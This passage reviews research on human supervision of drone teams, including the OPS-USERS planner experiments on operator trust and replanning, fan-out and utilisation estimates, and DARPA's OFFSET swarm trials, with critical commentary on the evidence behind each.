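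The gain in area searched also narrowed as the replanning interval lengthened. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when prompts were less frequent. New tracking and attack tasks reached the vehicles only when the operator approved a plan, so a longer wait left them more spare time to search. At 120 seconds they covered about as much ground as the consenters' vehicles. A designer might therefore get much of the extra coverage by updating the plan less often. But the test of whether the consenters' advantage varied with the interval was not significant (p = 0.501), so this narrowing could be due to chance.

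The number of targets found is more convincing evidence of human skill. Even at 120 seconds, when both groups searched similar areas, consenters found over 20% more targets. They were probably better at choosing where to look and when to return to a place already searched. A target can move into an area after a drone has left, so covering new ground is not always the best way to find it.

Prompting people more often did not help them guide the search. Consenters covered less ground and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds, but they did about equally well at 45 and 120 seconds. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then let 29 people set the interval themselves. Participants found the fewest targets in sessions that started at 30 seconds, even though they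 could change the interval immediately.

Operators had much less room to improve tracking, because the software already kept track of targets 79–99% of the time. This required estimating how quickly each target's position was becoming uncertain and sending a vehicle back before the target was lost. With several targets and vehicles moving at once, a person could hardly do these calculations fast enough. Operators could help only indirectly, by creating search tasks to find lost targets again.

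Operators may still affect tracking. In the dial experiment, vehicles tracked targets for significantly less time when the setting started at 30 seconds. The reason is unclear, because people reviewed plans about equally often whatever the starting value. Cummings and colleagues also caution that they tested only a narrow range of scenarios. With more targets, or fewer vehicles to follow them, the planner might lose track more often and a person might help more.

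Attacks on hostile targets followed fixed rules. Once the operator marked a target as hostile, the armed drone shadowed it until ordered to fire. Changing the plan offered little advantage here, and the two groups neutralised almost the same number of hostile targets (p = 0.974).

That result also limits the value of the 50% gain in targets found. Cummings and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as destroying as many targets as possible, but the consenters found more targets without destroying more hostile ones. Ten minutes may have been too short for a difference to appear. The timing of the chat messages that gave permission to fire may also have limited the number of attacks. In a reconnaissance mission, finding more targets would be valuable in itself.

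Consenters were busy for an average of 44% of the session, well below the 70% at which performance tends to fall, although this doesn't count time spent watching the display. The average comes from nine of the best performers and may not apply to people who struggled with the system.

### Dividing tasks between person and machine

Cummings and colleagues used the results to recommend who should do each part of the mission, but only some of their recommendations follow from the comparison with the obedient operator.

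| Task | Recommended division | Evidence from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Person and software together | Consenters found more targets |
| Tracking | Software | Consenters did no better than the obedient operator |
| Identifying targets | Person | None, because a person did this in both conditions |
| Neutralising hostile targets | Software positions the armed drone and a person decides whether to fire | Changing plans made no difference, and a person approved launches in both conditions |

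Cummings and colleagues reserve target identification for people because mistakes could have severe consequences and automatic target recognition had made little progress. They want a person to decide on weapon release for a similar reason. Both judgements are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them because it had no version in which software identified targets or fired without approval.

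In neutralising targets, operators who intervened in the plans did no better than one operator who never did, so the claim that this task "benefitted from a collaborative" effort needs similar care. The software did spare operators the work of keeping the armed drone in position. The only human contribution the system required for this task was approving the shot, and the experiment did not measure how good those approvals were.

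The recommendation on search has better support, and it involves both person and machine. Neither could have done the task as well alone, since the person had no time to plan routes for four vehicles and the software could not plan far enough ahead. The planner also treated any higher-scoring plan as an improvement. Cummings and colleagues point out that a plan that scores 1% better by a fixed formula may be no better in practice, because the formula may not reflect what matters at that moment. People often prefer to keep a plan that is good enough.

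### What an average operator adds

The published gains come from comparing the most cooperative third of the participants with the planner. They show how much good guidance can add, but they are little evidence of how an ordinary military operator would perform in the same role.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection could matter. If all nine consenters increased the area searched by 30% and the other 22 participants made no difference, the average gain across all 31 people would be about 9%. If the other 22 instead reduced the area searched by 10%, the average gain would be less than 2%.

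Operators can make the system perform worse. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) reported that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own rapid changes increased their workload and reduced the vehicles' performance. Leaving these operators out removes the cases in which human guidance was most likely to do harm.

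Using one person for all 27 obedient sessions is a smaller problem. An operator who immediately accepts every plan makes few choices, so another obedient operator would probably have got similar results. But this person still had to identify targets and may have become faster with practice, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of guidance. Data from one person also can't show how much obedient operators differ from one another, so the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the comparison.

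Clare's thesis provides a better estimate for ordinary users because it compares whole groups of participants with the obedient operator. Each participant flew two missions, with 30 people in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The table shows the share of the map their vehicles had searched by the end, with the difference from the obedient operator in brackets.

| | 30 people, 60 missions | 48 people, 96 missions |
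|---|---|---|
| Obedient operator | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Average of all missions | 61.7% (+10%) | 63.0% (+12%) |
| Best results | 76.6% in the top 11 missions (+36%) | 85.0% in the best mission (+51%) |
| Poor results | 53.2% in the bottom 26 missions (−5%) | 16 missions worse than the obedient operator |

The average participant therefore improved coverage by about 10%, a third of the 30% in the headline result. In the larger experiment, one mission in six would have covered more ground if the operator had simply agreed with the software. In the smaller one, a group of 26 missions, over two-fifths of the total, did slightly worse on average than the obedient operator. Human guidance helped overall, but operators differed by much more than the average benefit.

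These numbers are also weak because the obedient result comes from a single mission. If that run was unlucky and an obedient operator would typically cover 60% of the map, the average gain in the larger experiment would shrink from 12% to 5%. The experiments also differed from the original one in that missions lasted 20 minutes, operators could change the planner's priorities, and prompts in the smaller experiment appeared when a new plan was at least 5% better rather than at fixed intervals. Clare's comparison covers only the area searched, so the average operator's effect on targets found, where the consenters had their clearest advantage, remains uncertain.

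### How much depends on the software

Operators helped partly by compensating for a planner that could not look far ahead, a weakness that better software can reduce. Whitten (2010), in *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, compared the original OPS-USERS search method with one that used more information and planned further ahead. The new method found more targets, both with and without a simulated human operator.

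A planner of this kind would presumably leave less for a person to improve, so the 50% gain should not be treated as a lasting measure of human ability. But Whitten's simulated operator cannot show how much real people would add to the better planner. They might find other ways to help once they no longer had to direct vehicles to obviously neglected areas.

Operators can also respond to things that the planner does not model. In OPS-USERS, the researchers assumed that targets would not react to the vehicles, whereas a real enemy might hide when it heard a drone. They also assumed that nothing could destroy the vehicles, and the planner took no account of uncertainty about the vehicles' condition. *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) describes later outdoor flight tests in which vehicle failures and environmental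 uncertainty affected the results. An operator's judgement could be more useful in such conditions than in a simulation without them, although the operator would also have more problems to deal with.

Longer missions could have the opposite effect. Operators can probably stay alert for ten minutes with regular prompts, but they may not guide a search as well on a real patrol, which may last for hours with little to do. *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains* describes a four-hour mission designed to study boredom and lapses of attention, also with one operator and several vehicles.

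The recommendation to leave target identification to people depends even more on the technology of the time. Cummings and colleagues expected identification to remain a human task "for the near future" and thought better sensors might eventually help. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, and confirming a machine's labels worked better than manual labelling in the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues. People and software may therefore now share identification, as they shared search in OPS-USERS. The risk of striking the wrong people is still a reason to keep a person involved, but a person working without software may now make more of those mistakes than one who checks the software's labels.

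## Operator agreement and attitudes

The nine consenters in the MIT experiment did significantly better than the other 22 participants, although everyone had the same training, vehicles and planner. In their 2010 paper on the experiment, Cummings and colleagues examined whether participants' ways of working with the planner, opinions of unmanned aircraft or past experience could explain the difference. Later experiments with the same system gave operators more influence over the planner or tried to change how much they trusted it.

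### Agreeing to look at a plan

The researchers used a clustering method to group participants who behaved similarly. Consenters reviewed new plans at about the rate of the prompts. Mixed consenters did so only some of the time, and dissenters essentially ignored the prompts and reviewed plans when they chose. Clare and colleagues later wrote that at least a third of the participants ignored the prompts, which would mean 11 or more dissenters and at most 11 mixed consenters.

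The terms "consenter" and "dissenter" refer only to when people looked at plans. A dissenter might accept every plan they opened, while consenters changed almost a third of theirs. A dissenter who pressed the replan button every 15 seconds would also consult the planner more often than a consenter whose prompts came every 45 seconds. Some of the worst results came from people who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly, so their problem may have been impatience with the planner rather than refusal to use it.

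Rapid replanning could do harm by keeping the map hidden, because the experiment's single screen showed either the map or the plan comparison. If each review takes ten seconds, reviewing every 30 seconds uses a third of the mission and reviewing every 15 seconds uses two-thirds, which is close to the 70% ceiling even before any time spent labelling targets. Frequent changes of plan may also disrupt the vehicles. Clare, whose doctoral thesis builds on these experiments, cites work by Walker and others (2012) on "neglect benevolence", the idea that people controlling a decentralised swarm should sometimes leave it alone until its behaviour settles.

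Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, reports that even consenters did not follow the prompts exactly, and reviewed plans more often than prompted when prompts came only every 120 seconds. Following the prompts was not enough to do well, because the obedient operator followed all of them and found fewer targets than the consenters.

### Attitudes, military experience and video games

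Cummings and colleagues found that poor performance was associated with negative attitudes to unmanned aircraft, and that people who played video games tended to collaborate more with the planner and perform better. In a later paper on the same data, they also reported that the consenters had no military experience and that participants with military experience had negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles.

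These correlations cannot be combined to show that military experience harms missions by giving people a negative attitude that leads them to ignore the planner. If military experience had a correlation of 0.5 with negative attitudes, and negative attitudes had a correlation of 0.5 with poor performance, the correlation between military experience and poor performance could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

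The groups were also small. In the follow-up experiment with adjustable prompts, about a third of participants had military experience. If the share was the same here and military experience was unrelated to consent, the chance that none of the nine consenters had any would be about 1.5%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although researchers who compare groups on many characteristics will sometimes find a striking difference by chance.

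Even a real correlation would not show what caused what. People who dislike drones may ignore a drone planner's prompts, but if participants gave their opinions after the missions, a frustrating session could have caused the dislike. Gamers may find a busy screen easier to manage, which would explain both why they kept up with the prompts and why they did well. Participants were also told to review plans when prompted, so consenters may simply have been people who follow instructions carefully, which would help with the rest of the job too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one factor themselves, for example by training a random half of participants to respond to every prompt.

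*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a master's thesis, reports that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and others did not always understand what it was doing. To address these complaints, one follow-up experiment let operators change the planner's goals. Another let them set the timing of the prompts.

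### Letting operators set the prompts

Because so many participants had ignored the fixed prompts, Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial that set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turned the prompts off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Median setting over the mission | Mean setting over the mission |
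|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 102 seconds |

The starting value strongly influenced the settings people chose (p < 0.001). A designer who picks a default therefore makes much of the decision for the operator, even when the operator can change it.

The starting value did not significantly affect how often people opened the planning screen, though (p = 0.466). Clare and colleagues say that the chosen interval "aligned closely" with actual behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.325, so the dial setting accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier report on the experiment by Maere, Clare and Cummings, describes operators as favouring particular intervals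 whatever the starting value. That description fits how often they opened the planning screen better than how they set the dial.

The dial did help with workload. When the interval between prompts was fixed, shorter intervals made operators busier. With the dial, neither utilisation nor operators' own ratings of workload and confidence differed significantly between the three starting intervals.

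Mission performance did not improve overall. People destroyed more hostile targets with a starting interval of 45 seconds than with any other, but the prompts seem unlikely to have caused this, because the average dial setting did not correlate with any measure of performance. Each person's three missions used different scenarios. If a particular scenario always came with the same starting interval, differences in map difficulty could explain the result.

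The best rate of replanning may also depend on the mission's purpose. Maere and colleagues found that more replanning was associated with more targets destroyed but poorer tracking. Hart found a similar trade-off in four-hour missions, where busier operators did better at searching for and destroying targets while the software did worse at tracking them. A plausible reason is that new tasks draw vehicles away from the targets they are following.

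### Letting operators change the planner's goals

The complaint about priorities concerned the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to score plans. Designers choose what the formula counts and how much each part weighs. Suppose plan A scores 0.8 for searching and 0.4 for tracking, and plan B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Plan A scores higher if the formula counts only searching, but plan B scores higher, by an average of 0.70 to 0.60, if both have equal weight.

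In the master's thesis, Clare tested three versions of the planner with 30 participants. One had a fixed formula, one let the operator choose a single goal, and one let the operator choose any combination of goals, weighted equally. Each person flew two missions, and the rules of engagement changed during one of them.

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, reports that operators who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the algorithm's objective function less often than operators limited to one goal. But mission performance did not differ significantly. If each version had ten participants, as the design suggests, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of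 about 1.25 standard deviations or more, and could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Choosing a single goal, such as finding new targets, helped operators achieve it, but also led to some violations of the rules of engagement, including destroying a target without permission. The system required the operator to approve every launch, so a person must have approved these strikes. Operators who had told the planner to pursue one goal may have paid less attention to everything else.

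People can prefer a planning tool that gives them more control even when it produces worse plans by the official measure. Clare describes an experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The version of the tool with a fixed formula produced the best plans for target value and mission time, but participants gave their highest ratings to the version that offered the most control. They had also considered risk and distance, which the official measure left out. Their plans may have been better than their scores, or the extra criteria may have distracted them.

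### A feedback loop of trust and workload

In the doctoral thesis, Clare built a computer model of how trust, workload and performance affect one another during a mission. It works as a loop:

1. The operator compares the performance they expected with the performance they see. Someone who expected the vehicles to have searched 40% of the map by now, but sees only 30%, perceives a shortfall of a quarter.
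2. A shortfall lowers the operator's opinion of the planner, and trust falls.
3. An operator with less trust intervenes more, mainly by creating search tasks.
4. Interventions can improve the search, but they also add to the operator's workload.
5. The resulting performance feeds into the next comparison.

The loop can correct itself. If the vehicles neglect part of the map, the operator trusts the planner less and sends a vehicle there. Coverage then improves, the operator's trust recovers, and the operator can intervene less.

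The same loop can also lower performance. An overloaded operator loses track of the situation and intervenes at poor moments. The resulting drop in performance lowers trust and prompts still more interventions. Operators of OPS-USERS could not break the loop by switching to manual control, because every plan had to go through the planner. Where operators can turn the automation off, those with little trust might stop using it altogether, so the model may not describe them well.

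Clare tested the model against two sets of data from OPS-USERS and one from an experiment with simulated search-and-rescue robots. As a stronger test, Clare used the model to predict what would happen if operators began a mission with more or less trust, then ran the experiment with 48 people.

### Priming operators to trust less

Before the missions, participants read a passage intended to raise or lower their trust in the planner. Clare also varied a reference line on the performance graph and how promptly the graph updated.

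The clearest result was among people who often played computer and video games, who were more likely to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed towards lower trust performed 10% better than gamers primed towards higher trust. For example, if the high-trust gamers searched 60% of the map, the low-trust gamers would have searched 66%. This difference is nearly as large as the average participant's 12% advantage over the obedient operator in this experiment.

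According to Clare, the model accurately predicted the effect of priming, but there are reasons to be cautious about the 10% figure. It applies only to gamers, and an experiment with three manipulated factors and several performance measures offers many opportunities to find a difference in some subgroup by chance. The figure also compares two primed groups, so some of the gap may exist because the favourable passage harmed performance. In that case, reading the sceptical passage would improve performance by less than 10% compared with reading neither passage.

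### Why more agreement and less trust can both help

The consenters, who looked at plans when the planner offered them, did best by cooperating with it, while the gamers in Clare's study did better when they trusted the planner less. These results are compatible because an operator can open every plan promptly and still doubt that it will be good. The consenters did roughly this, changing 30% of the plans.

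One group may also have started below the best level of intervention and the other above it. Suppose, as an invented example, that *n* interventions in a mission increase the area searched by 3*n* − *n*²/4 percentage points. The first term is the benefit of directing vehicles to neglected areas, and the second is the growing loss from overload and disruption. The gain peaks at 9 points, with six interventions.

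The effect of advising operators to trust the planner less depends on how often they already intervene. An obedient operator, who never intervenes, gains nothing. A trusting gamer who intervenes three times gains 6.75 points, and would gain 8.75 if lower trust raised the number to five. A dissenter who intervenes eleven times gains only 2.75 points and would do better by intervening less often, so trusting the planner less would lower the dissenter's score further.

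In the best of Clare's earlier missions, operators performed search tasks and reviews frequently, which supports the idea that more intervention can help. In the 2010 experiment, however, operators could be prompted to do 20 reviews in ten minutes, and those who also replanned rapidly on their own had less to gain from the extra intervention.

The right amount of trust also depends on the function. OPS-USERS was short-sighted when searching but good at tracking known targets. A well-informed operator would question its search routes and leave its tracking alone. A single rating of trust in "the automation" cannot capture this difference, nor can a passage that makes people more sceptical of everything the planner does.

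### Gaming under stress and during boredom

Lin's (2017) doctoral thesis at the University of Central Florida, *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, examined gaming in a different simulator. Participants supervised several drones while analysing images and authorising weapon releases. Lin varied how much other work they had and used two intermediate levels of automation.

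People with more gaming experience performed better and felt less distress, which Lin thinks may reflect skills carried over from games. Men and women differed in some measures of stress and performance, but these differences were no longer significant once Lin accounted for gaming experience. This makes practice a more likely explanation than gender, and suggests that training could give some recruits the skills they lack.

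In Lin's study, heavier demands increased workload and distress. The level of automation changed how much people relied on the software but not their workload, so operators may hand over more decisions without feeling less busy. Conscientious people were more engaged and performed better when demands were higher. This lends some support to the idea that the MIT consenters did well because they were careful workers, although Lin did not study consenters.

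In Hart's four-hour missions, participants who played games more than once a week did worse at destroying hostile targets. Hart tested 39 people and obtained complete data from 30. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, only four targets appeared, and prompts came every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants had internet access, magazines and two other people in the room, and they spent most of the time distracted. Those who kept more of their attention on the mission tended to perform better, especially at tracking.

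Gamers may perform well during ten busy minutes but poorly on a quiet patrol. This could be because they get bored or because they place too much trust in software that seems to work without intervention. Hart's experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### Selecting and training operators

Cummings and colleagues considered their findings relevant to choosing and training operators. The case for recruiting gamers is mixed, since gaming was associated with cooperation and better performance in short missions, but also with excessive trust and worse performance in long ones. Gaming experience is also an indirect measure, so recruiters could instead use a simulator to test whether candidates respond to prompts, notice neglected areas and stay attentive after two hours. This would also avoid rejecting capable people who have little interest in games.

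The case for screening out people with military experience or negative attitudes is even weaker. It rests on correlations in a sample of 31. Armed forces will also presumably need to draw many operators from their existing staff. A negative attitude might be a reasonable response to a planner that keeps producing bad plans, so finding out what sceptical operators object to could be more useful than replacing them.

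Clare's experiment suggests that reading a short text before a mission can change how people use a planner. A training text would be most defensible if it described the planner's actual strengths and weaknesses, such as its short planning horizon, and explained when intervening tends to help. None of these experiments compared such a briefing with a generally sceptical one. The missions lasted 10 or 20 minutes, so they do not show whether the effect would persist through weeks of experience with the planner.

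The evidence for changing the interface is better in one respect, because the researchers controlled which version people used. An adjustable prompt rate evened out workload, and a choice of several goals improved awareness, but neither clearly improved mission performance. Both may still be useful on long missions or when operators are close to overload. The default prompt rate is worth testing separately, since so many people never changed it. OPS-USERS could also run on two screens, so that an operator could review a plan while still seeing the map.

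## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

The operators in the OPS-USERS experiments supervised four vehicles each. Armed forces hope for far more, but the number one person can supervise depends on how much each vehicle relies on its operator. An operator can usually manage only one drone when steering by hand, but several when approving the drones' decisions, provided those decisions are quick and infrequent. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of automated road vehicles, reports that published estimates range from 2 to 12 vehicles and attributes much of the disagreement to researchers confusing monitoring vehicles with interacting with them.

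### Calculating fan-out

The usual estimate of fan-out needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up, which is IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's time:

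fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a drone works well alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. During those 60 seconds, the operator has time to help four other drones, so the fan-out is five.

This assumes that the vehicles are alike, that they work independently and that each gets help the moment it needs it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell dropped the last assumption by adding waiting time (WT):

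fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone waits 15 seconds before the operator attends to it, fan-out falls from five to three (60/30 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell used data from the busier session of their four-drone strike experiment and found that waiting lowered predicted capacity by 36% under management by exception and by up to 67% in the other versions.

They present the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, and even the limit may be too high for a larger force. An operator with one drone never has a queue, but waiting time depends on the number of vehicles, so delays measured with four drones would probably be too short for a calculation about eight.

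Interaction time can grow as well. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator with more robots has more to remember about what each is doing. If that raised interaction time from 15 to 20 seconds, the first formula would give four drones instead of five. They also warn against treating a long neglect time as good in itself. A robot that drives at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done.

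Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can operate unattended from the time a person thinks it can. An operator who trusts the example drone for only 30 of its 60 seconds checks it twice as often as necessary, which reduces the fan-out to three. One who trusts it for 90 seconds leaves it without the attention it needs for the last 30. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

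*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation to reach the opposite conclusion, that the largest possible team is always at least as big as the basic formula predicts. This is because the formula uses average times, while the maximum team size also depends on how much those times vary and the order in which the operator helps the robots. The conclusions may differ because a simulated operator can follow a schedule perfectly, whereas most of the waiting in the strike experiment came from operators who had not noticed that a drone needed them.

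### Why performance falls above 70% utilisation

Under the basic formula, utilisation is the number of vehicles divided by the fan-out. In the example, three drones would keep the operator busy for 60% of the mission, four for 80% and five for all of it. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies in which performance became significantly worse once utilisation exceeded 70%. By that standard the operator should have three drones, even before allowing for any waiting.

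Queueing theory helps explain why problems start well before an operator is busy 100% of the time. Drones need help at irregular intervals, so requests sometimes arrive together. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle, and the operator is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of an interaction.

| Utilisation | Average wait with 15-second interactions |
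|---|---|
| 50% | 15 seconds |
| 70% | 35 seconds |
| 80% | 60 seconds |
| 90% | 135 seconds |

These estimates of delay are somewhat too high for a small group of vehicles, because a drone that is already waiting makes no new requests. But waits still grow slowly at first and then very quickly. The 70% ceiling is a rule of thumb, since nothing changes abruptly at that point. It needs to be lower if a 35-second delay would lose the target, and could be higher if drones can circle safely for five minutes.

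### Monitoring fifteen aircraft and controlling three

A drone may need its operator's attention because something is wrong with it or because its mission requires a decision. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied the two cases separately in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, using experienced military operators in a simulated control room in Israel.

Five operators first monitored the health of simulated aircraft, including their engines and radio links. They began with five aircraft, using a paper checklist of 13 readings for each and a screen that showed one aircraft's readings at a time. Checking an aircraft took five minutes, and the operators found the work exhausting within an hour.

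The researchers then improved the display in steps. Once the software marked abnormal readings and put all the aircraft on one screen, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. A later version showed a single status icon for each aircraft on the map and alerted operators if an aircraft left its route. With it, they could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft. Porat and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15. The same five people took part throughout, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

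With that many aircraft, operators were mostly responding to warnings. Checking one aircraft still took about two minutes, so checking all 15 would have taken half an hour. The researchers also added graphs of each reading over time. Operators then usually found the cause of a fault in under five minutes, compared with an average of 13 before, but they spent more time investigating, so they could supervise only ten aircraft.

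The limit for monitoring also depends on what is being monitored. Coventry University recommends about five vehicles per person, based on its study in which 24 people watched three to nine simulated road vehicles in a suburb. Following traffic around a vehicle presumably takes more attention than waiting for an engine warning.

The number of vehicles one operator could supervise fell much further when the operator had to control missions and cameras. Porat and colleagues asked ten operators to track a moving vehicle through a city with either one aircraft or a linked pair. The operators kept a camera locked on the vehicle 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with the single aircraft. With the pair, they had to control only one camera at a time, while the second aircraft positioned itself relative to the first.

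The same operators then used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended, and the other three finished with only some success. The published conclusion that one operator can control up to three aircraft is therefore too generous for a mission like this.

Three aircraft were easier to manage when they all watched the same building and the operator had software aids. One aid moved the camera through a list of chosen points, and another made one aircraft follow a second. Operators had to report vehicles that entered or left the building and track any suspicious ones. The table compares single operators with teams on this task.

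| | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Missed suspicious vehicles | Duplicate reports | Time for the mission to stabilise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, two operators | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 15% | 10 minutes |
| Two aircraft, one operator | 2% | 4% | 0.7% | 5% | 6 minutes |
| Two aircraft, one operator with aids | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 5% | 2 minutes |
| Three aircraft, three operators | 1% | 1% | 0% | 25% | 13 minutes |
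| Three aircraft, one operator with aids | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 8% | 3.5 minutes |

With two aircraft, a second operator added almost nothing. The pairs found the job boring, made more duplicate reports and took longer to get organised. With three aircraft, the pairs missed significantly fewer vehicles than single operators, although only the single operators had the aids. Neither arrangement worked well with four aircraft. Single operators felt lost among the four video feeds, and some ignored at least one of them, while the pairs talked constantly and repeated each other's reports. Between five and eight people took part in each comparison, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

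Porat and colleagues conclude that one operator does better when tasks are similar or the areas to watch overlap, because nobody has to coordinate, and that a team does better otherwise. A ground robot patrolling a border fence needed a team of two because a person still had to drive it. When one operator drove and the other watched the fence, they missed 2% of the hazards on it and took three seconds to identify a hazard. A single operator doing both jobs missed 5% and took nine seconds.

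### Directing drones as teams

The fan-out formula assumes that an operator deals with vehicles one at a time. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, makes the same assumption but also models how operators choose which vehicle to help next. An operator who can give one instruction to a whole group could in principle control many more vehicles.

Suppose the 15 seconds of help after every 60 seconds of flight now serves a group of 20 drones. One operator could then supervise five groups, or 100 drones, with each drone taking up 1% of the operator's time. But individual drones still develop faults or run low on fuel. If each drone also needs 15 seconds of separate attention every 25 minutes, it takes up another 1% of the operator's time, so even this small amount of individual attention halves the number of drones the operator can supervise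 to 50.

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020), Planke, Lim and colleagues had five aerospace students in Australia search for simulated wildfires. The mission started with three drones and had three ten-minute phases, with more drones added in each later phase. Participants could assign drones to teams, each with its own area, and software then helped divide that area and plan routes.

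Participants managed fairly well with three drones but found it harder to control more than six. Their average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 7.8 in the last, while their self-rated situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 4. Planke and colleagues say that complexity grew exponentially with the number of drones because the drones could interact with one another. The number of pairs grows more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of drones, rising from 3 pairs among three drones to 15 among six.

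Most participants controlled drones individually at first and switched to directing teams as the number of drones grew. They tended to keep better track of the situation when they directed teams. The experiment can't establish that directing teams caused this, because participants chose when to switch and there was no condition without teams for comparison. Some never switched, and said the automation was not transparent or reliable enough to trust.

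Participants using team control still had to attend to individual drones by fixing faults, reassigning drones and sometimes operating a sensor by hand to locate a fire. At times they failed to step in when a drone needed help because they were busy with something else, had missed the problem among all the other information, or assumed the software would solve it.

Delegating whole tasks also helped when two people shared a set of drones. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested six pairs of young men who regularly played video games and had no experience with drones. Each pair used up to five drones to search for vehicles in two neighbouring areas. The pairs performed best overall when they could call a "play", such as monitoring a road, and let the software manage both the flight and the camera. Aids that only helped them manage the cameras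 helped less.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The US defence research agency DARPA tested group control on a much larger scale in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held six field exercises at military training towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise, held in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

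Their team prepared each mission plan in advance and divided it into phases. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and started each phase when conditions seemed right. In the first phase, aircraft and ground robots usually surveyed buildings, and in later phases the vehicles acted on what the survey had found. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a particular building, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries flew home while others took their place.

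The main shifts used 81 to 93 real vehicles plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked much the same to the commander, so the total was always above 100. The largest shift had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, but two commanders shared the work and the researchers recorded no data on either commander.

To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these signals with the noise level in the room to estimate workload. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues nevertheless write that commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions can be true if the episodes were short, since ten episodes of about three minutes each would give the same total. Adams told Oregon State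 University (2024) that the episodes lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

The 3.2% figure is less precise than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and used an average from a model of a different task. A commander watching a virtual town probably has the heaviest visual workload at the busiest moments, which a constant average hides. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

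The commanders' ratings suggest the job was not overwhelming. In the first seven shifts for which Adams and colleagues report ratings, overall workload averaged between 22 and 37 on a scale of up to 100. But the researchers asked for ratings only about every ten minutes, so they could easily have missed a short crisis. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so ordinary soldiers would probably find the job harder, at least at first.

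The single commander also relied on other people, who watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on the commander's orders and changed the batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in the air. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles: a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander planned the mission and did not direct the vehicles. A large swarm may therefore reduce the number of operators per vehicle without reducing the total staff by nearly as much.

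### Why a large swarm limits individual judgement

The OFFSET organisers placed printed tags around the town to represent hostile people, civilians, explosives and other objects. A robot's camera read the tag, software looked up its meaning, and the robot responded as necessary, for example by "securing" an adversary over a short-range radio link. This was a sensible way to test swarm coordination, but reading a tag replaced the hardest judgement in a real attack, which is whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. Low workload in such an exercise is not evidence that the commander could have made that judgement for every robot.

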